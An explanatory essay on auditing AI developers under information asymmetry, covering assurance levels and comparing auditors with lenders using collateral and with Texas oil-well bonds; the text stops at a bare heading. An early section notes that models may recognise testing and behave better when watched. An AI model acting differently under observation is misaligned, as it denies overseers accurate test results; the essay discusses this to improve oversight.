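# How outside auditors can judge AI developers they cannot see into: screening, collateral and verification

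## What outsiders cannot see inside an AI developer

In AI auditing, independent experts check whether AI developers are as careful as they claim to be. The practice is new, and it faces a problem economists call information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that the other cannot observe. For example, if a developer announces that its newest model has strong safeguards to stop criminals from using it to build a weapon or break into a computer network, an outsider may be unable to check whether that is true.

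Anyone with an account can send dangerous requests to the public product and note which ones it refuses. Outsiders can also read the developer's safety policy and the "system card", a report on test results that often accompanies a new model. These reports can give little detail on how the developer reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Beyond that, outsiders have to take the developer's word. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) described the same gap. Dozens of organisations had adopted AI ethics principles, but users could not verify that any of them deserved trust. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, has since created AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes outside audits. Its aim, he writes in *The Launch of AVERI*, is that "it isn't just the companies certifying that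 the guardrails are solid".

### Withheld facts and unknown facts

The public product combines a model with filters on its inputs and outputs, standing instructions, and monitoring of users, and an outsider sees only how the whole combination behaves. To learn what the model would do if the filters failed, a tester needs a version without them, which only the developer can supply. The developer also has models that the public never sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outside checks should work, lists research models, previews for business partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any product on sale.

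Outsiders also cannot see training records, which show what data went into a model, how much computing power each project used, and whether the company carried out a large training run that it never announced. They cannot see the company's security either. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any of the safeguards, and at least two leading companies have already lost research secrets to theft. Incidents are hard to count from outside because, as Avin and colleagues point out, a developer that reports its own mishaps damages its reputation while its competitors may stay silent. Outsiders also do not see how the company decides to release a model. Minutes and decision logs would show who signed off and whether anyone pressed the safety team to narrow its tests to meet a launch date.

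The developer knows much of this but withholds it, often for good reasons. Privacy law protects some of the data, competitors would like the training methods, and a full account of how a model might help make a biological weapon could help someone make one.

Some facts are unknown even to the developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings of the test. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe that nobody is watching or controlling them. Even a thorough search for dangerous behaviour establishes only a minimum level of danger, since testers may have missed the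 worst behaviour. Mallen does think there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. But a company may also be unaware that an intruder has copied its files, or may keep such poor records of its computing power that it cannot say what all of it was used for.

An auditor's options depend on whether the developer is withholding facts or does not know them either. If the developer is withholding facts, the auditor can demand the records or penalize the developer for not disclosing them. If nobody knows the facts, there are no records to demand, so somebody has to run an experiment, which may not settle the question.

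### The economic terms

Economic models of information asymmetry usually give the better-informed party a type, which is a hidden characteristic, such as "safe" or "risky", that stays fixed throughout the parties' dealings. Much of the theory of lending and insurance uses types. A state is a hidden condition that can change over time and that its owner may not fully know. An AI developer's hidden condition often looks more like a state, since one software update can weaken controls that worked the week before, and in 2026 several developers found their systems acting in ways they had not expected.

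Adverse selection arises when terms set for the average participant drive out the good ones and leave the bad. George Akerlof gave the classic account in a 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one, a "lemon", will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars prefer to keep them at that price, so the cars left for sale are worse than average, and buyers lower their offers. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI, because responsible developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money.

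In an invented example, a hospital group wants to buy a year's use of a model. A careful developer spends $9 million to supply it and a careless one spends $5 million. The $4 million difference is the cost of testing and safeguards. The hospital group would value the careful developer's model at $10 million and the careless one's at $6 million, but it cannot tell them apart because both developers make the same promises. If half of all developers are careful, the hospital group will offer at most the average value, $8 million. The careful developer cannot supply the model at that price, so it leaves the market or drops its safeguards. Knowing this, the hospital group now offers no more than $6 million. The hospital group and the careful developer lose a deal that would have left them $1 million better off in total. Any reliable check costing less than $1 million would have saved that deal.

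The result depends on the share of careful developers. If they made up at least three quarters of the market, the average value would reach $9 million and they could stay, though a careless rival would then receive $4 million for care it had not taken. The example also leaves out what real customers learn from experience and gossip. Brundage and colleagues argue from incentives here and do not estimate how strong the effect is among AI developers.

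Moral hazard occurs when a party takes less care because others bear part of the loss and cannot see what it does. If a criminal uses a poorly guarded model to attack a bank, the bank and its customers suffer most of the damage, so the developer has less reason to spend money on preventing such attacks than they would like. Adverse selection and moral hazard can occur together, and an outsider who sees only the bad result may be unable to tell which caused it.

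There are two broad remedies, screening and signalling. In screening, the uninformed party designs choices or tests that lead the informed party to reveal what it knows. An insurer does this when it offers a cheap policy with a large deductible alongside an expensive one with a small deductible, and a lender can do it by asking for collateral, an asset the borrower forfeits if a stated bad outcome occurs. In signalling, the informed party takes a step that a worse party would not find worth taking. A developer that opens its files to hostile experts sends a signal if a careless developer would have too much to lose by doing the same. A press release about safety is a poor signal because a careless developer can issue one as easily as a careful one.

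### Evaluation and audit

Public discussion tends to treat evaluation and auditing as the same job. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a report on new laws in California, introduces evaluators as people who audit AI systems. An evaluation is any testing or analysis of an AI system or a developer's practices. An audit is independent verification of a developer's claims, with evaluation against a standard, using non-public information.

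A biologist who measures how well a model answers questions about pathogens is evaluating it. An auditor might start from the developer's claim that it tested the model for biological risk and held it back until it passed. The auditor would then ask for the test logs and the record of the decision, repeat some of the tests, and look for proof that the model in the laboratory is the one customers now use. California has not yet settled the legal meaning of "audit". Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one setting up a registry of evaluators. A group of experts is due to advise in November on whether to define an adequate audit.

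An evaluation can be correct and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe four ways of making it:

- The testers examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test, so that the result no longer describes what customers use.
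- Each component passes on its own, but the assembled system does harm. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may still help someone who splits the request across several.
- The public service is secure while the servers that store the weights are not.

They therefore want auditors to judge the whole company, including its computing hardware and management, and to treat tests of single models as one part of the evidence.

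### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary in depth, and readers need to know how deep an audit went. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

In the table, black-box access means auditors can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights. The cost estimates carry "very high uncertainty", and the dates for the upper three levels assume that somebody pays for the preparatory work.

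| Level | Length of audit | Access to models | Estimated cost | Feasible when (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, several versions | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box, key systems | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
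| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | White-box, with checks on the hardware itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They run their own tests on one system, read some internal documents and interview a few key staff. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard methods reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They would miss gaps between the documents and what people actually do, as well as any deliberate concealment.

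Brundage and colleagues nevertheless call this level "the peak of current practices in AI", because most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user. They count a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Fortune (2026) likened AAL-1 to the external evaluations that AI companies already arrange, but ordinary evaluations fall short of that level. Later in 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that such work is rushed because the companies "have all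 the bargaining power".

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff across departments, inspect records of how the company used its computing power, and check that the model they tested is the one in service. These checks expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that what they sampled resembles the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

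The top two levels no longer assume that the company is acting in good faith. At AAL-3, auditors may examine anything, for years, and someone other than the company must pay them. They still have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control inspections, using unannounced visits, several independent teams, and tamper-evident records built into the hardware. It is meant to work even against a company that cheats whenever it can, leaving only the risks of evasion methods nobody has thought of and undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography.

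Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet feasible, though elsewhere in the paper they call AAL-3 "very difficult" and only AAL-4 "infeasible". The hardest obstacle is showing that nothing important is missing, which an auditor must do to rule out deception. An employee can, for example, carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick. Confidentiality is another difficulty, since the records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones a company most needs to protect. Engineers had built ways to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but had tried them only on small models that were not in commercial use.

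A finding can become misleading within days, so these levels require constant monitoring. Either automatic systems, which are still immature, or embedded assessors can do this. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside the company for a period under agreed terms. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from demand for audits, so their candour about the upper levels is more credible than the dates they give.

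### Why compare auditors with lenders and insurers

Lenders and insurers are a useful comparison because they also set terms for customers whose prospects and conduct they cannot fully observe, and they lose money when they judge badly. They have spent a long time developing methods for this, and others have long studied where those methods fail. However, banks see enough defaults, and motor insurers enough crashes, to price their losses, while the AI harms that worry auditors most are new, possibly catastrophic, and so far too rare for anyone to calculate a premium.

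## Bank loans: how collateral sorts borrowers

A bank that lends to a business usually knows less about its prospects than the owner does. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed that charging a higher interest rate to make up for risk can leave the bank with worse customers and lower profits. Bester (1985), in *Screening vs. rationing in credit markets with imperfect information*, argued that a bank can avoid this problem by offering a choice of two loans, one with collateral and a low rate, the other with no collateral and a high rate. Safe borrowers pick the first and risky borrowers the second, so the bank can infer from the choice a risk it could not observe. Records of millions of loans partly support this theory.

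### Why a higher interest rate can backfire

In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, the bank knows a project's average return but not its risk. Of two projects with the same average return, the riskier one fails more often but earns more when it succeeds. The added risk helps the borrower and hurts the bank, because the borrower keeps everything above the agreed repayment if the project does very well. If it fails, the borrower loses only the collateral it pledged, and the bank bears the rest of the loss.

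Owners of risky projects will accept higher rates than owners of safe ones. As the rate rises, the safest applicants drop out first, which is called adverse selection. The bank earns more from each borrower who repays, but a smaller share repay, so beyond some point raising the rate further reduces the bank's profit.

In an invented example, every loan is 100 and everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average outcomes. Savers ask for no interest and banks compete, so each bank needs to recover exactly 100 per loan on average. A safe project pays 125 with probability 0.9, and a risky project pays 187.5 with probability 0.6. Both pay nothing if they fail, so both pay 112.5 on average.

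If the bank could tell the projects apart, it would ask safe borrowers to repay 111.1 and risky ones 166.7, and either kind of borrower would gain 12.5 on average. Because it can't, and half the applicants are safe, three projects in four succeed and the bank has to ask everyone for 133.3. A safe project earns only 125 when it succeeds, so its owner doesn't borrow. Only risky borrowers remain, and six in ten of them repay, so the bank collects an average of 80 per loan and has to raise the repayment to 166.7. The safe projects go unfunded, although each would have created 12.5 more than it cost, on average.

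Risky borrowers in this example can still get a loan if they pay enough. Stiglitz and Weiss reserve the term credit rationing mainly for cases where some applicants receive loans and the bank refuses others who look identical, even if they offer to pay more. This can arise in the example if nine applicants in ten are safe and each default costs the bank a further 20 in legal fees and delay. At a repayment of 125 everyone applies, and the bank averages 106.2 per loan. If it asks for slightly more, the safe borrowers leave and the average drops to 67. Even at 187.5, the most a risky borrower can pay, the bank averages only 104.5, so it asks for 125. If savers do not supply enough money at that return to fund every applicant, the bank turns some away. It also refuses anyone who offers more than 125, because only a risky borrower could make that offer.

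The rate can also change what a borrower does, which is called moral hazard. Suppose a firm can choose either project, and the safe one now pays 165 when it succeeds. The firm prefers the safe project as long as the repayment is below 120. Above 120, it does better with the risky project because it repays only six times in ten. When the firm switches, the bank's average return falls from 108 to 72, and the project's average payoff falls from 148.5 to 112.5.

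When a bank can sort applicants into groups, such as by industry, it may refuse to lend to a whole group at any interest rate. Stiglitz and Weiss point out that the excluded group's projects may be the more valuable ones when the borrower's and bank's gains are counted together. The bank considers only its own return, which is low if it has trouble filtering out the group's risky projects.

Stiglitz and Weiss claimed only that rationing may occur under plausible assumptions, and later work narrowed the claim. Stiglitz (1995) acknowledges in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* that other economists showed rationing would disappear from the 1981 model if firms sold shares instead of borrowing. Shareholders receive a risky project's gains as well as bearing its losses, so a risk-neutral shareholder values two projects with the same average return equally.

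### How a choice of loans reveals risk

Stiglitz and Weiss doubted that asking for more collateral would solve the problem. In their model, the bank offers every borrower the same contract. Collateral makes any given borrower more careful, but requiring a lot of it can also attract riskier borrowers. The owners who can pledge the most are wealthy, and wealthy people tend to be more willing to take risks. Some became wealthy by winning risky bets. A cautious owner with modest savings may be unable to pledge enough.

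Bester's bank asks some borrowers for more collateral than others. Clemenz (1986), in *Screening vs. Rationing*, quotes a 1984 version of the argument, in which banks compete through "contracts with different collateral requirements and interest rates" and borrowers sort themselves by the contract they choose. In equilibrium, the bank does not reject any borrowers.

The choice works because pledging collateral costs a risky borrower more than a safe one. In the example with equal numbers of safe and risky borrowers, a safe borrower loses its collateral one time in ten and a risky borrower four times in ten. Pledging an extra 10 therefore costs the safe borrower 1 on average and the risky borrower 4. Cutting the repayment by 10 saves the safe borrower 9 on average but the risky borrower only 6, because it repays less often. A safe borrower is therefore willing to pledge much more collateral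 than a risky one in return for a slightly lower rate.

To find the right amounts, let R be the repayment on the secured loan and C the value of the collateral to its owner. The bank recovers only 80% of C, since seizing and selling property is expensive. The two loans have to meet four conditions:

- **Zero profit on the secured loan.** Competition leaves the bank with exactly 100 from safe borrowers: 0.9R + 0.1 × 0.8C = 100.
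- **Zero profit on the unsecured loan.** Risky borrowers repay 166.7 with probability 0.6, which also gives the bank 100.
- **Incentive condition for risky borrowers.** They must gain no more from the secured loan than the 12.5 they gain from the unsecured one: 0.6(187.5 − R) − 0.4C ≤ 12.5.
- **Incentive condition for safe borrowers.** They must prefer the secured loan to the unsecured loan and to not borrowing, both of which leave them with nothing: 0.9(125 − R) − 0.1C ≥ 0.

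The third condition simplifies to 0.6R + 0.4C ≥ 100. Many combinations satisfy it, but seized collateral loses a fifth of its value, so competing banks ask for the least collateral that keeps risky borrowers out. That amount is about 96.2, with a repayment of about 102.6.

| Loan | Repayment on success | Collateral | Safe borrower's average gain | Risky borrower's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
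| Secured | 102.6 | 96.2 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Unsecured | 166.7 | None | 0 | 12.5 |

The risky borrower is indifferent between the two loans, and would choose the unsecured one if the secured one required a little more collateral. The safe borrower clearly prefers the secured loan. The bank can now tell the borrowers apart by the loans they choose, without examining either project, and both projects get funded.

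Using collateral to sort borrowers leaves the safe borrower with an average gain of 10.6, compared with 12.5 if the bank could see that it was safe. The difference of 1.9 is the value lost when the bank seizes and sells the collateral of the one safe borrower in ten who fails. The risky borrower gains the same amount as it would if the bank knew its type.

Collateral sorts borrowers only if risky borrowers don't want the secured loan, so public policy can help or harm the sorting by changing what they gain from the alternatives. If a government subsidized unsecured loans so that risky borrowers had to repay only 150, the collateral needed from safe borrowers would fall to about 67. But *Collateral, Rationing, and Government Intervention in Credit Markets* finds that subsidies for investors who cannot get private loans have the opposite effect. In its model, these subsidies make it harder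 to keep high-risk borrowers from imitating low-risk ones, which increases rationing.

### Where the choice stops working

Suppose the safe borrower has only 50 to pledge. To break even on safe borrowers alone, the bank would ask for a repayment of 106.7. A risky borrower would gain 28.5 from that loan, compared with 12.5 from the unsecured one, so risky borrowers would take it too. With equal numbers of each, the bank would recover 90 per loan and lose 10. If it raised the repayment to 120 to break even across both kinds of borrower, the safe borrower would lose 0.5 on average and leave. The safe project again goes unfunded, this time because its owner has too little collateral to show that it is safe.

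The share of safe borrowers also matters. If 95 borrowers in 100 were safe, a bank could offer everyone an unsecured loan with a repayment of 113. Safe borrowers would gain 10.8, slightly more than from the secured loan, because covering the defaults of the few risky borrowers would cost them less than pledging collateral. But a rival bank could then lure the safe borrowers away with a lower repayment and a little collateral, leaving the first bank with the risky ones. With so many safe borrowers, no set of loans in this simple model survives competition.

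In *Collateral and Rationing*, Besanko and Thakor (1987) find that collateral sorts borrowers when banks compete, but that a monopoly bank in their model never uses it. They also find that banks may still ration credit when borrowers have collateral to offer, which qualifies Bester's claim that banks need not reject anyone.

Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. In an experiment reported in *Moral hazard and credit screening* (Capra and colleagues, 2009), lenders combined collateral with the interest rate, and participants with different levels of risk chose different contracts. Moral hazard did not prevent this sorting. The experiment shows that people can respond to such a choice as the theory predicts, but not how often real banks rely on it.

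### Why secured loans often go to riskier borrowers

Bester's theory seems to imply that secured loans should default less often, but bankers tend to expect the reverse. Early studies supported the bankers' view. Berger and Udell, in *Collateral, loan quality, and bank risk* (1988, published in a journal in 1990), found that about 30% of American commercial and industrial loans were unsecured, and that secured loans carried a higher risk premium, which is the part of the interest rate that a lender charges for the chance of default. Jiménez and Saurina, in *Collateral, type of lender and relationship banking as determinants of credit risk*, studied more than three million loans in Spain from 1988 to 2000 and found that secured loans were more likely to default.

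These results do not refute the theory, because the theory concerns only risk the bank cannot see. Banks can look up past defaults and read accounts. A bank that knows a firm is risky may insist on collateral to limit its losses and give the owner a reason to be careful. A firm with excellent accounts can borrow without pledging anything. Sorting by choice matters among the firms that still look alike after these checks.

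Invented figures show how both patterns can hold at once. Consider 1,000 firms with clean records and 1,000 with past defaults:

| Firms | Number with secured loans | Their default rate | Number with unsecured loans | Their default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 100 | 2% | 900 | 4% |
| Past defaults | 800 | 15% | 200 | 20% |
| All firms | 900 | 13.6% | 1,100 | 6.9% |

In each group, firms that pledged collateral default less often than firms that did not, as Bester predicts. Across all firms, those that pledged collateral default about twice as often, because most of them come from the group the bank already knew to be risky. A researcher who compares all secured loans with all unsecured ones would see only the last row.

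### Separating known risk from hidden risk

In *Determinants of Collateral*, a Bank of Spain working paper, Jiménez, Salas and Saurina (2004) tried to separate known risks from hidden ones, using the bank's register of over two million loans to Spanish firms between 1984 and 2002. About 8% of the loans running one to three years had collateral, as did about 50% of the longer ones. The researchers counted a firm as a known risk if it was already in default on one loan when it took out another. They treated a firm with a clean record that defaulted within the following year as a possible hidden risk, since the lender may not have seen the trouble coming.

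If safe borrowers use collateral to show that they are safe, firms that later default should have pledged it less often. In the 2004 paper, they pledged it more often. The table shows how much more likely their loans were to be secured, in percentage points, than loans to firms with no such default.

| Firm | Short-term loans | Long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| Already in default on another loan | 13.9 | 10.4 |
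| Clean record, had borrowed before, defaulted the following year | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| First-time borrower, defaulted the following year | About 2.4 | About 2.4 |

Jiménez and colleagues nevertheless saw traces of sorting in these figures, because the effect is smallest for first-time borrowers, about whom banks know least. They attribute this to a mix of two kinds of lending in the data. Sometimes a bank demands collateral because it already suspects trouble, and sometimes a safe borrower offers it as proof of quality. The second practice lowers the figure for first-time borrowers.

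This evidence is indirect. A firm with no recorded default may still have had weak accounts that worried its bank, so the middle row includes both known and hidden risks. The difference between first-time and experienced borrowers is statistically clear for long-term loans but not for short-term ones. Even for first-time borrowers, the sign is the opposite of what sorting alone would produce.

The journal version, *Determinants of collateral* (Jimenez, Salas and Saurina, 2006), again used Spanish loans from 1984 to 2002 but reached a different result. It reported direct evidence of a negative association between collateral and a borrower's hidden risk, as theories of adverse selection predict. The association appeared among borrowers with short histories. Firms with past repayment problems still faced greater demands for collateral. The two versions disagree about the sign, which suggests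 that the answer depends heavily on how researchers isolate what the bank did not know.

A better test needs information that the researcher has and the lender lacks. *Tests of Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Theories of Collateral* (Berger, Frame and Ioannidou, 2010) uses a credit registry that showed the researchers, but not the lender, which payments a borrower had missed at another bank. The paper compares two explanations for collateral. In "ex ante" theories such as Bester's, collateral deals with what the borrower knows before the loan begins, while in "ex post" theories it deals with what happens afterwards, for example by discouraging the borrower from taking reckless risks.

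According to the published 2011 article, the ex post theories explain more of the lending. Among customers who had dealt with the lender for only a short time, there was evidence of sorting, since those with more hidden risk pledged less collateral. The study found no such sorting among established customers. Its measure of hidden risk is the most convincing of the three, and by that measure Bester's mechanism operates mainly where lenders and borrowers are new to each other.

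Other results from the 2004 Spanish paper fit this reading. For long-term loans, each extra year with a bank lowered the probability that a firm had to post collateral by about a quarter of a percentage point. Firms already in default got no such benefit. Jiménez and colleagues infer that banks ease their terms because they learn who is reliable, rather than because long acquaintance makes them trusting. Lenders that are poor at judging a business also appear to rely on collateral instead of their own judgement. Savings banks, which had less experience of lending to firms, demanded collateral more often than commercial banks did. For firms that had borrowed before, the gap was 8.7 percentage points on long-term loans and 11.4 on short-term ones.

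Banks also asked for collateral more often when the economy was weak. An extra percentage point of economic growth lowered the probability that a long-term loan was secured by about two percentage points. The authors could not explain this effect from existing theory. It is hard to explain with a model in which each borrower has a fixed type, unless bad times change who applies. It would be less surprising if firms that were safe in a boom became risky in a slump.

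### What sorting requires of a borrower, and of an AI developer

Collateral can reveal a borrower's type only if the borrower knows it. Suppose a firm in the original example thinks its project is equally likely to be safe or risky. It would gain 11.5 on average from the secured loan and about 6 from the unsecured one, so it would take the secured loan whichever kind of project it has. If every firm were in this position, the bank would learn nothing from their choices and would lose about 3.8 per loan.

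Sorting by collateral also requires the borrower's type to stay fixed. If a firm is safe when it signs and turns risky a month later, its choice of loan was honest but no longer describes it. Lenders guard against this with covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave while the loan lasts.

Collateral sorts borrowers only if they know how risky they are and have enough wealth to make a costly pledge, and if the bank can see when they default. Banks can see defaults easily because missed payments show up in their own books. If a bank noticed only half of all defaults, borrowers would lose their collateral half as often, and the pledge would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

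A customer or regulator could offer an AI developer a similar choice. The developer could accept light inspection and post a large bond, which it would forfeit if its model caused a specified harm. Or it could post no bond and pay for constant inspection. A developer that knew its safeguards were sound would tend to choose the bond.

AI developers meet these conditions only in part. A developer knows whether it skipped a test or ignored a warning from its safety team, and a bond could help reveal this. But a bond cannot reveal what the developer does not know, and an update can make a safe model risky after the developer has posted the bond. The largest developers could pledge substantial sums, though perhaps not enough to cover the damage from a catastrophe, and a careful start-up could be in the same position as the safe borrower with only 50. Default is also harder to observe than in lending.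 The public would notice if a model shut down a hospital's computers, but it might never learn that someone had stolen the model's weights, and a bond would give the developer another reason to keep quiet about the theft.

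## Texas oil wells: bonds against harm a firm cannot pay for

A bank asks for collateral to protect its own money. People who live near an oil well have no contract with its owner, so they cannot demand security, and governments sometimes demand it for them. In 2002 Texas began to require every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee provided in advance to cover a duty or a harm. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that the rule greatly improved the environmental record of small producers and reduced their output. Most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better records.

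### When a firm has too little to lose

A court can order a firm to pay for the harm it causes but cannot collect more than the firm owns. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose an accident would cause 100 in damage. Taking care costs a firm 0.5 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. This prevents an average of 1 in damage a year, so care is worth its cost, and a firm that could pay the full 100 would take it. A firm with assets of 10 can lose only 10, so care saves it an average of 0.1 a year, and it doesn't take care. It would if it had more than 50 at stake, because 1% of 50 is 0.5.

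Firms may also stay in business when they should close. Suppose the small firm earns 1 a year before accident costs. Without care, it causes an average of 2 of harm a year but pays only 0.2 of that, so it gains 0.8 by operating while society as a whole loses 1. Even if it took care, precautions and the remaining accidents would cost 1.5 a year, more than the business earns.

A bond can deal with both problems, but a firm with 10 cannot deposit 100. It can instead buy a surety bond, a guarantee from another company, the surety. If the firm fails to pay, the surety pays and then tries to recover the money from the firm. The fair yearly price of a guarantee for 100 is 1 for a careful firm and 2 for a careless one, so a firm that spends 0.5 on care saves 1 on the guarantee if it can prove its care. A firm that earns 3 a year stays in business and takes care, but the firm that earns 1 cannot afford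 both the care and the guarantee, so it closes.

A surety bond gives firms more reason to take care only if the surety can tell careful firms from careless ones and charge the careless ones more. The surety therefore takes on the auditor's problem of judging firms, and it loses money if it judges badly. In Texas, insurers base premiums on a driller's safety history and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

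### What Texas required

When a well stops producing, its owner has to plug it, or seal it so that it does not leak into groundwater or the air. Plugging costs money and brings in no revenue. If the owner goes bankrupt or disappears before plugging the well, the state becomes responsible for what is called an "orphan" well.

The Hamilton Project (2023), an economic policy group, argues that lawsuits deter natural gas producers less than firms in many other industries because most producers are small or medium-sized and bankruptcy limits what they have to pay. In Texas, four in five producers took in less than about $1.05 million a year, and one in five took in less than $27,000, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Boomhower puts the cost of contaminating a single water source at about $4.3 million.

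Few orphan wells do that much damage. He estimates the average damage at about $120,000 per well, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, and warns that the estimate depends on many strong assumptions. Plugging a well cost the state about $14,300 on average, so a bond that covered only plugging would leave most of the expected damage uncovered.

Texas had required bonds from some producers since 1991. The legislature extended the requirement in June 2001, and the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, began to apply the new rule in March 2002. *Section 91.104* of the Texas Natural Resources Code lets a producer post a bond for individual wells, a blanket bond for many wells, a cash deposit or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. The 2001 law kept two other options available until September 2004, according to *C.S.H.B. 2020*, the Texas Legislature's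 analysis of a later bill.

Boomhower used the commission's records on 10,489 producers, which cover monthly output, licences, orphan wells and violations. Each firm had to post its bond when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month that the commission had assigned and the firm could not change. For a year, some firms were bonded and others were not, while all faced the same oil prices, so Boomhower compared the two groups' output month by month. He measured firms' departures and environmental damage by comparing Texas before and after the rule, and used Louisiana, where the rule did not apply, as a check.

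### Who left the industry

The table shows the share of firms that left in each year, by size of firm.

| Year starting in March | All firms | Smallest fifth | Second-smallest fifth | Largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9.2% | 16.5% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| 2002, when the rule took effect | 14.9% | 28.3% | 22.1% | 7.1% |
| 2003 | 5.5% | 8.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, the rule caused an extra 5% to 7% of all firms to leave in 2002. The comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5%. Departures then fell below their earlier level, so some of these firms might have left within a few years anyway.

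Many of their wells kept producing under new owners. Among leases (rights to produce oil or gas from a piece of land) held by the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% changed operator in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. For these firms' high-quality leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The largest firms' leases changed operator at the usual rate.

Output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when they became bonded. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output, which suggests that the bond caused the drop. Some of the production that stopped altogether was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

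### What happened to wells and violations

Before the rule, departing firms left behind about 0.08 orphan wells for each lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 afterwards. The total fell from about 16 orphan wells a month to about 3. When Boomhower gave more weight to firms with more leases, the rate per lease fell by 65% for all firms and by 76% for the smallest four fifths.

Violations of the rules on water protection and plugging fell by 25% overall and by 33% among those smaller firms. The number of blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69%. The estimated fall is 51% when Texas is compared with Louisiana.

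Boomhower's "after" period for orphan wells starts in March 2003, by which time any firm that left had already renewed its licence under the new rule. A firm that quit in 2002 to avoid posting a bond therefore counts in the "before" period. If such firms abandoned unusually many wells, the comparison overstates the lasting improvement. The bias is probably small, because the fall in orphan wells among small firms is about as large when the comparison covers five years on each side instead of three.

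For violations and blowouts, the "after" period starts in June 2001, when the law passed but before any firm had to post a bond under it. Firms may have improved early to get a better price from insurers. The early date also makes it harder to rule out other causes, although the other Texas oil and gas rules of 2001 and 2002 were mainly procedural. Half of the blowout records lacked the permit number needed to link them reliably to a firm, so Boomhower used statewide totals and could not tell which firms improved.

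### Did bad operators leave, or did the others take more care?

A bond can reduce harm by sorting, when worse operators leave and better ones take over their wells, or by discipline, when the operators who stay take more care. Both happened in Texas. The American Economic Association's summary says that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market and that improved practices also contributed to the fall in violations.

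The fall of a third in small firms' violations does not show how much came from sorting and how much from discipline. Imagine 100 firms of equal size. Twenty are careless and commit 10 violations a year each, and the other 80 commit 5 each, so the total is 600. If the careless firms leave and the others take over their wells and run them as carefully as their own, the total falls to 500. If the remaining firms then cut their violations by a fifth, it falls to 400, and sorting and discipline each account for half the drop. But the total would also fall to 400 if no firm left and every firm cut its violations by a third. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to follow the same firms over time.

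Sorting also worked differently in Texas than in the choice of loans in the previous section, where safe borrowers revealed themselves by choosing to pledge collateral. Texas required all producers to provide security. Firms that could not afford a bond left, so some careful firms with thin profits may have left along with the careless ones.

Sorting would be less effective among AI developers because only a few are at the frontier. If one left, customers would have few alternatives, and nobody could be sure that those were safer. So a bond would have to work mainly through discipline.

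A firm's size may also be a poorer guide to safety in AI than in oil. Boomhower's model assumes that accidents at different wells are independent, so a firm with many wells can pay for an accident at one with income from the others. But a flaw in an AI model can affect all of its customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments.

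### What bonds cost

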